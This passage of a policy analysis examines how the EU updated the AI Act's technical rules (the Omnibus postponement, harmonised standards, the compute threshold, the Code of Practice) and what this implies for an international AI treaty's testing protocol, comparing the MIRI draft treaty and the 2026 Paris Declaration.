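The Commission cannot yet use Article 41 for GPAI models because it has never requested a standard on how to evaluate them. Before writing common specifications on elicitation or on isolating test environments, it would have to request a standard and wait for the standards organisations to refuse, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. That could take years. Using its power to set common rules in place of an inadequate Code would be faster, because that power does not depend on a failed request.

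### Relief or reward

The best argument for the postponement is that no harmonised standard for the Act had legal effect on 2 August 2026. The first, on quality management, gained it ten weeks later. Without the postponement, a small company selling a CV sorter would have had to work out what an "appropriate" level of accuracy was and defend its answer to a national authority, which some countries had not yet set up. It might also have had to redo the work when the standards came out. Small companies often cannot afford the lawyers and auditors that large ones use for this work.

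Critics can reply that standards are voluntary and that the requirements had been public since July 2024. A company does not need a European standard to start keeping logs or to decide who can overrule the software. The Omnibus also postponed all three sections together, although work on some subjects was further along than on others. Lawmakers could have started the duties on record-keeping and human oversight in 2026 and postponed only those on accuracy, bias and cybersecurity, where engineers lack agreed methods. This would have been harder to administer, but people applying for jobs and loans would have had some protection sooner.

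The complaint that the EU rewarded delay also has some merit. Companies that spent money to be ready for August 2026 ended up no better off than those that waited, and both groups will remember this at the next deadline. The institutions that wrote the postponement are partly to blame for the delays that made it necessary. Recital 40 lists common specifications and guidance, both written by the Commission, among the things that were late. National governments were late in setting up their authorities, and their ministers voted for the postponement in the Council.

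On balance, some postponement was justified, because enforcing vague requirements against small companies before standards or functioning authorities were in place would have been unfair and probably ineffective. The case for postponing everything was weaker, and moving the dates did not speed up the standards.

The new dates may also be too early, because the missing standards are likely to leave companies little time to prepare. If the standards slip again, the EU will have very little time to react. A second postponement that moved as fast as the Omnibus would take effect by 2 December 2027 only if the Commission proposed it by 27 March, before the standards are due.

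### The October 2026 proposal on standard-setting

The Commission has since proposed to reform the system that produces the standards, publishing its proposal on 6 October 2026. It had opened a public consultation on 24 September 2025, two months after evaluating the existing rules (European Commission, *Commission seeks views on future of European Standardisation*, 2025). In March 2026, a Commission official told a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, that the revision was a core part of the EU's competitiveness plan (EESC, *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework*, 2026).

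It addresses a problem that goes well beyond AI. New legal requirements often take effect before companies have the technical information they need to meet them, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile*, a Romanian news report. The Commission estimates that developing a European standard takes six years on average and wants to cut this to four.

The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* describes the main changes. The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) describes these deadlines as binding. Companies could make wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions. Other standards organisations could contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, and the Commission could send some requests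 to bodies other than the three official ones. Eunews also reports that a digital platform would track progress in real time.

The proposal is more cautious about common specifications than about outside documents. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene*, a fuller Romanian account, reports that the Commission wants to clarify the use of common specifications as a specific fallback. That may make them easier to use if it settles questions such as how long a "reasonable period" is, but it would not give the Commission a general power to replace standards.

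The most useful change for AI may be to let companies use interim results to support conformity while a full standard is still in progress. The draft of EN 18286 was public from October 2025, almost a year before the final version had legal effect, and under such a rule a company might have been able to rely on the draft in the meantime. A draft could change after companies have built their procedures around it, so they would probably want some protection during the switch to the final version.

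The proposal would also give the public free access to the roughly 3,650 harmonised standards that support EU law. This follows from the Court's ruling in *Public.Resource.Org*. Standards bodies often sell their standards, so they would have to replace that income. New transparency requirements for these bodies overlap with the European Ombudsman's November requests to the Commission, so Parliament and the Council could write some of her requests into law.

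Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal, and neither appears to have adopted a position by early December 2026. Even if the proposal moved as fast as the Omnibus, it would enter into force around 13 June 2027. By then, CEN and CENELEC expect to have delivered several of the missing AI standards.

The four-year target would not have solved the AI Act's problem either. The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, so if they arrive in April 2027, they will have taken just under four years. Lawmakers allowed two years between the Act's entry into force and the start of the first high-risk rules. Standards that take four years would miss a deadline like that by a wide margin unless the Commission requested them about two years before the law was final.

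## What the EU record shows for a treaty with an annexed testing protocol

Since 2023 the EU has tried five ways of supplying or updating the AI Act's technical rules. The table compares them as of early December 2026. Its last column covers what a company must do when it tests a model or system.

| Instrument | Who decides | Who can block | Legal force | Planned time | Actual time | Did evaluators' duties change? |
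|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold, by delegated act | Commission | Parliament or Council | Binding | About 6 months from a draft, with no date for starting | 16 months since the first report of an update, and no known draft | No |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, under the AI Office | Commission, by finding it inadequate; each provider, for itself | Voluntary | 9 months | 12 months | Yes, in detail, for signatories |
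| Later interpretation of the Code | AI Office, in talks with signatories | Nobody in advance | None of its own | No timetable | 6 months to the first meeting; over 15 to a study of one commitment | Slightly |
| Harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies; Commission | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity | 23 months | 41 months for one standard; 42 and counting for the rest | Not for GPAI models; testing standards for high-risk systems still missing |
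| Digital Omnibus | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Parliament or Council | Binding | 256 days, to beat the start of the high-risk rules | 250 days | Postponed for high-risk systems, unchanged for GPAI models |

### The long procedure worked and the short one never started

The Omnibus became law in 250 days, while nobody has reported even a draft of the delegated act. On paper, a delegated act is the easier way to change a rule, because it needs no vote in Parliament or the Council. The Omnibus involved far more bodies. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the resolution that adopted it, lists opinions from the European Central Bank and two advisory bodies, joint work by two parliamentary committees and opinions from three more. According to Mondaq, negotiators also failed to reach the deal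 they had expected in late April, because they disagreed about products that already fall under EU safety law.

The most likely explanation is the deadline. Without the Omnibus, the high-risk rules would have started on 2 August 2026 with no harmonised standard in effect, and companies, governments and the Commission all wanted to avoid that. Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. A law with that much support can move quickly through almost any procedure. The Code's drafters also had a fixed deadline.

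The threshold has no such date, so the Commission can put off deciding whether the threshold should track the frontier or a fixed level of capability, and either choice will draw objections.

A deadline alone is not enough, though. CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for most of the AI standards and faced few consequences, because lawmakers postponed the start of the high-risk rules.

Only the Code made detailed changes to how companies test their most capable models, and no company has to sign it. Article 55 refers to the state of the art, so its testing duty can also change somewhat without an amendment, but a treaty that used the phrase would have to give somebody the authority to decide what it means in a given year.

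### What each instrument corresponds to in a treaty

The nearest treaty equivalent of a delegated act is an annex amendment by tacit acceptance, which takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object before then. Governments that do not object are treated as having accepted it. The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, the main treaty on ship safety, uses this procedure for most of its technical annex. A committee of the parties adopts a change by a two-thirds majority, and governments then normally have at least a year to object. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise, it takes effect six months after the objection period ends for every party that did not object.

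Both procedures treat silence as consent, but they differ on who can propose a change. Only the Commission can write a delegated act, so France and Germany could press for a higher threshold but could not formally propose one. Any party to the shipping convention can propose an amendment. This is an advantage for a treaty, because the EU's threshold stalled before there was a text to vote on. An AI treaty could also let its technical staff propose amendments.

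An objection from Parliament or the Council stops a delegated act for all 27 states, whereas a government that objects to a shipping amendment usually exempts only itself. Exemptions would do much more damage in an AI treaty because a few countries host nearly all the leading developers, so one exemption could remove most of the models the protocol was written for. If the drafters copied the tonnage rule but counted AI computing capacity instead of ships, the United States could probably block any amendment alone.

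An amendment adopted by tacit acceptance at the shipping convention's pace takes at least 18 months to take effect, compared with about six for a delegated act. If algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a threshold meant to track that capability would be about five times too high by then. If frontier training compute grows fivefold each year, a threshold meant to track the frontier would be about eleven times too low. An AI treaty would need a much shorter period for objections, perhaps 60 or 90 days.

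The Code and the Commission's guidance correspond to guidance from a treaty secretariat, the permanent staff that serves the parties. Such guidance is quick to write but, like the Commission's, carries little legal weight. The AI Office has more influence than most secretariats because it can recommend a fine or open an investigation.

A treaty could partly make up for this by requiring each party to report whether its developers follow the current guidance and to explain any departures. The AI Office already expects something similar from companies that have not signed the Code. Publishing the guidance would also help, since the AI Office's advice on external evaluation does not appear to be public.

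A treaty's equivalent of a harmonised standard is a reference to a standard from an outside body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Drafters can refer to a dated edition or to whichever edition is current. EU law is close to the dated approach, because the Commission checks each standard before citing it. That check took three months for EN 18286. Referring to the current edition would be faster, but governments might be reluctant to let a body they do not control rewrite their obligations.

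In both cases the parties depend on how fast the outside body works. The EU waited 41 months for a standard on quality management, even though ISO had already published on the subject. Government AI institutes that run tests themselves might agree on methods sooner than a formal standards committee, but there is little evidence on this yet.

The Omnibus corresponds to a decision by a treaty's parties to move a start date. The match is imperfect because the Omnibus amended the law itself, and an ordinary treaty amendment would need ratification, which could easily take longer than the intended postponement. Drafters would therefore want to let a meeting of the parties postpone a duty by vote.

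That power would need a limit. Postponement is the easiest change to agree on, because the people who would have benefited from the rule seldom take part in the decision. The treaty could allow each duty to be postponed once, for no more than six months, and require the parties to publish their reasons.

### What the EU has and what a treaty could use instead

The EU has a permanent executive, a court and the power to fine companies. The Council can usually adopt a law with the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, if they represent at least 65% of the EU's population. An EU regulation binds companies in every member state without ratification.

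A typical treaty has few of the EU's tools for updating technical rules. Even if the parties amend an annex without ratification, the change may not bind companies until each government has updated its national law. Parties can avoid this delay by passing laws that refer to the annex "as amended", though some parliaments would not accept rules they had never seen. The main text is even harder to change. In their draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that governments have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty.

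Treaty drafters can compensate for some of this by deciding in advance what happens when nobody acts.

A fixed review date is the simplest option. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, but it can finish a review without proposing a new text. A treaty could require its technical body to propose a revised testing protocol by a set date each year, with the period for objections starting that day. The parties could still reject the text, but no official could hold it back by leaving it off a list of priorities.

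Automatic adjustment works for numbers. Suppose a treaty sets a compute threshold to track a fixed level of capability and cuts it by a factor of three each year. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, the threshold will be too high by a factor of (*a*/3)^*t* after *t* years. Without the scheduled cuts, it would be too high by a factor of *a*^*t*. The table gives both errors after two years.

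| True yearly fall in compute needed | Error with the schedule | Error if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 2.25 times too low | 4 times too high |
| Factor of 3 | None | 9 times too high |
| Factor of 5 | 2.8 times too high | 25 times too high |
| No fall | 9 times too low | None |

A rough schedule is therefore better than none unless progress nearly stops, in which case the parties could vote to suspend it. The EU could not simply copy this approach, because the Commission has not decided whether to raise or lower its threshold.

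No formula can update a test, so a testing protocol needs a default text. If the parties have not agreed on a new protocol by the review date, the technical body's latest draft could apply until they do. Letting the old protocol expire instead would reward any government that wanted no protocol. A government that disliked the draft would have a reason to negotiate. Companies had a similar reason to help finish the Code of Practice, because the Commission could otherwise have written the rules itself.

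The Commission's Omnibus proposal also set a default, under which the high-risk rules would have started on fixed dates even if the Commission had never declared its support measures ready. But EU lawmakers can change a default by the same procedure they used to set it, as they did with the original start date. Changing a treaty's default would be much harder, so companies and governments would have more reason to believe it would apply. A badly chosen default would also be hard to remove, however, and a government that could not accept it might withdraw.

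### Where the delays would recur in a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI because it expects such a system to cause human extinction. Their draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

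MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* bases these low limits on uncertainty about how much compute a dangerous model would need. Governments are far from accepting anything like this, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still saw no political will for it in the conference version they published in July. The draft is useful here because it specifies how the thresholds and tests would change.

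An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern by consensus. Under it, a technical body headed by a Director-General would run the system. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either country could veto it. The technical body would also test models trained within the limits, using methods it chooses and can update. All parties would meet to review the agreement every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues concede may be too long.

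This design avoids the EU's hardest problem, because the agreement's purpose determines which way the threshold should move. The agreement exists to prevent a dangerous level of capability, so the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues put past algorithmic progress at a factor of three per year. At that rate, the compute needed falls by about 9% in 30 days, which is a tolerable error. Between two review conferences it falls by a factor of 27, so a run of about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP could match what needed 10^24 at the start. The agreement would also restrict research on algorithms, which should slow this progress, though Scher and colleagues expect some to continue.

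The draft also leaves little room to argue over what counts as state of the art, because the technical body both chooses and runs the tests. The EU's closest equivalent to that body, the scientific panel, can only advise. The draft's commentary also addresses elicitation, since a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better.

Other parts of the draft could produce the same delays as in the EU. The draft sets no deadline for the Director-General to propose a new threshold, and the test results only "inform" whether one is needed. This is very close to the discretion that Article 51(3) gives the Commission. The Director-General would also depend on the two governments, which make the appointment for four years, can renew it once and can recall the Director-General at any time. A Director-General hoping for a second term might be slow to announce a limit that either government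 disliked.

The 30-day rule would also let a government block a new threshold without a public veto. A delegated act takes effect if no one objects, but under the MIRI draft a new threshold would be cancelled if the Council made no decision within 30 days. A government that preferred the old figure could therefore avoid a decision until the month was over. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again. Keeping a new threshold in force unless both countries agreed to cancel it would solve this, but neither government is likely to give up its veto.

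Each Council member can also veto updates to the tests by overruling the technical body. If that body found a better test for cyberattack skills, a government that expected its best model to do alarmingly well on it could block the test and keep the older, weaker one in use. In the EU, no single member state can veto the AI Office's interpretation of the Code.

The draft also leaves important details to later annexes, including a precise definition of AI chips and the procedure for monitoring training runs. Parties would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to locate their larger chip clusters and move them to declared sites. The EU needed about 29 months to draft a standard on quality management. If the annexes were late, the United States and China would have to choose, as EU lawmakers did in 2026, between starting with vague rules and postponing them. They could postpone quickly,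 since only two governments would have to agree.

Another proposal gives the decisions to AI safety institutes, which already do the testing. The forum post *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a paper that reviews treaty proposals made since 2023. The paper recommends a compute threshold above which developers would need audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of the institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Test methods could then improve as fast as the institutes' own practice. However, the institutes work for different governments and would have to agree before they could apply a new method everywhere.

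### The Paris Declaration

Governments have taken a much smaller step than either proposal calls for. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at which several governments and AI companies signed a declaration on AI safety. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They want shared standards, tools and methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". France published the text as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

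The declaration sets no date for reviewing its testing methods and gives no organisation the job of revising them, although it mentions that an existing network of government AI institutes can help make results comparable. It also has no enforcement mechanism, and BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was too weak.

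Its most useful promise for testing is a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. If they follow through, evaluators could add new methods without a vote, and outsiders could see what counted as good practice at a given time. The AI Office or a court could cite the repository in a dispute over the state of the art.

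Developers also committed to having ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The AI Act may not cover a model at those stages, so the voluntary text goes further than the binding one on this point.

The Dutch list of signatories has nine countries and nine companies, whereas Stanciuc and BetaKit counted six countries and ten companies. The three extra countries on the Dutch list are Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan also lists six signatories in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* and reports that those three countries took part in the meeting. They may have signed later, since the declaration stayed open, or the Dutch list may be wrong.

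The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks. Al Bayan also reported that the list of participants included no official EU representative. That is odd for a meeting about evaluation standards, because the EU already has a detailed set in Appendix 3 of the Code.

### How far the comparison holds

The EU record is a small sample. It covers one legal order over little more than two years since the Act entered into force, and the five instruments in the table affected each other because the same officials worked on several of them. The AI Office's work on enforcement, for example, took time away from work on the threshold. The record also includes only one power to change a compute threshold, and that power has not been used, so it cannot show how such powers usually work in practice.

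Enforcement began only in August 2026. Until then, a provider on the wrong side of the threshold risked no fine, so the Commission had less reason to correct the figure. Four months is too short to judge whether enforcement will change that.

The unchanged threshold is hard to count as a failure, because Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change it only "when necessary". The Commission may have concluded that 10^25 FLOP is still good enough, in which case the delegated power worked as lawmakers intended. Nobody outside can tell, because the Commission has not published a decision to keep the figure. A treaty could prevent this ambiguity by requiring the technical body to publish its reasons whenever it leaves a threshold or a test unchanged at a review.

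The EU's record can be read as a warning because the Commission did not produce a draft even in favourable conditions. Lawmakers had expected the threshold to change, governments, companies and scientists had all pressed for a change, and the Commission had the staff and legal authority to act. A treaty body would probably have a smaller staff and more governments to satisfy, some of which would be protecting their own developers. It is hard to see why such a body would do better with the same discretion.

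However, evidence about treaties should come mainly from treaties, and parties to the shipping convention have used tacit acceptance many times. A treaty body would also have one job, whereas the Commission spent early 2026 preparing to regulate dozens of companies. Governments that had negotiated a treaty on dangerous AI might care more about the threshold than the EU does, since the EU added its GPAI chapter late to a product-safety law.

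Scher and colleagues suggest the Chemical Weapons Convention's lighter procedure for technical changes as a model, but its record is mixed. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that was not on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals. The parties added agents of that family, and the change took effect in June 2020, about 27 months after the attack. They agreed on it despite severe political tension, but it was the first change to the lists since the convention entered into force in 1997, and it was prompted by a poisoning. By comparison, AI testing methods have recently needed revision within a year.

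The warning seems sound for the step before a vote, when somebody has to decide to propose a change. The EU had every advantage at that step and still proposed no change. The record is much weaker evidence about voting rules and objection periods, because no draft on the threshold reached Parliament or the Council. A treaty drafter who responded only by shortening the objection period would be fixing a stage the EU has not yet tried.

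The Omnibus allows a better test of whether deadlines matter more than procedure. It gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt a delegated act on overlaps between the AI Act and other product law, but the Commission's power over the threshold still has no deadline. Both powers follow the same procedure under Article 97. If the Commission meets the 2027 date while the threshold stays at 10^25 without explanation, that will support the view that deadlines matter more. If it misses the date, a treaty drafter would have good reason to rely on automatic adjustment and default texts rather than on deadlines alone.
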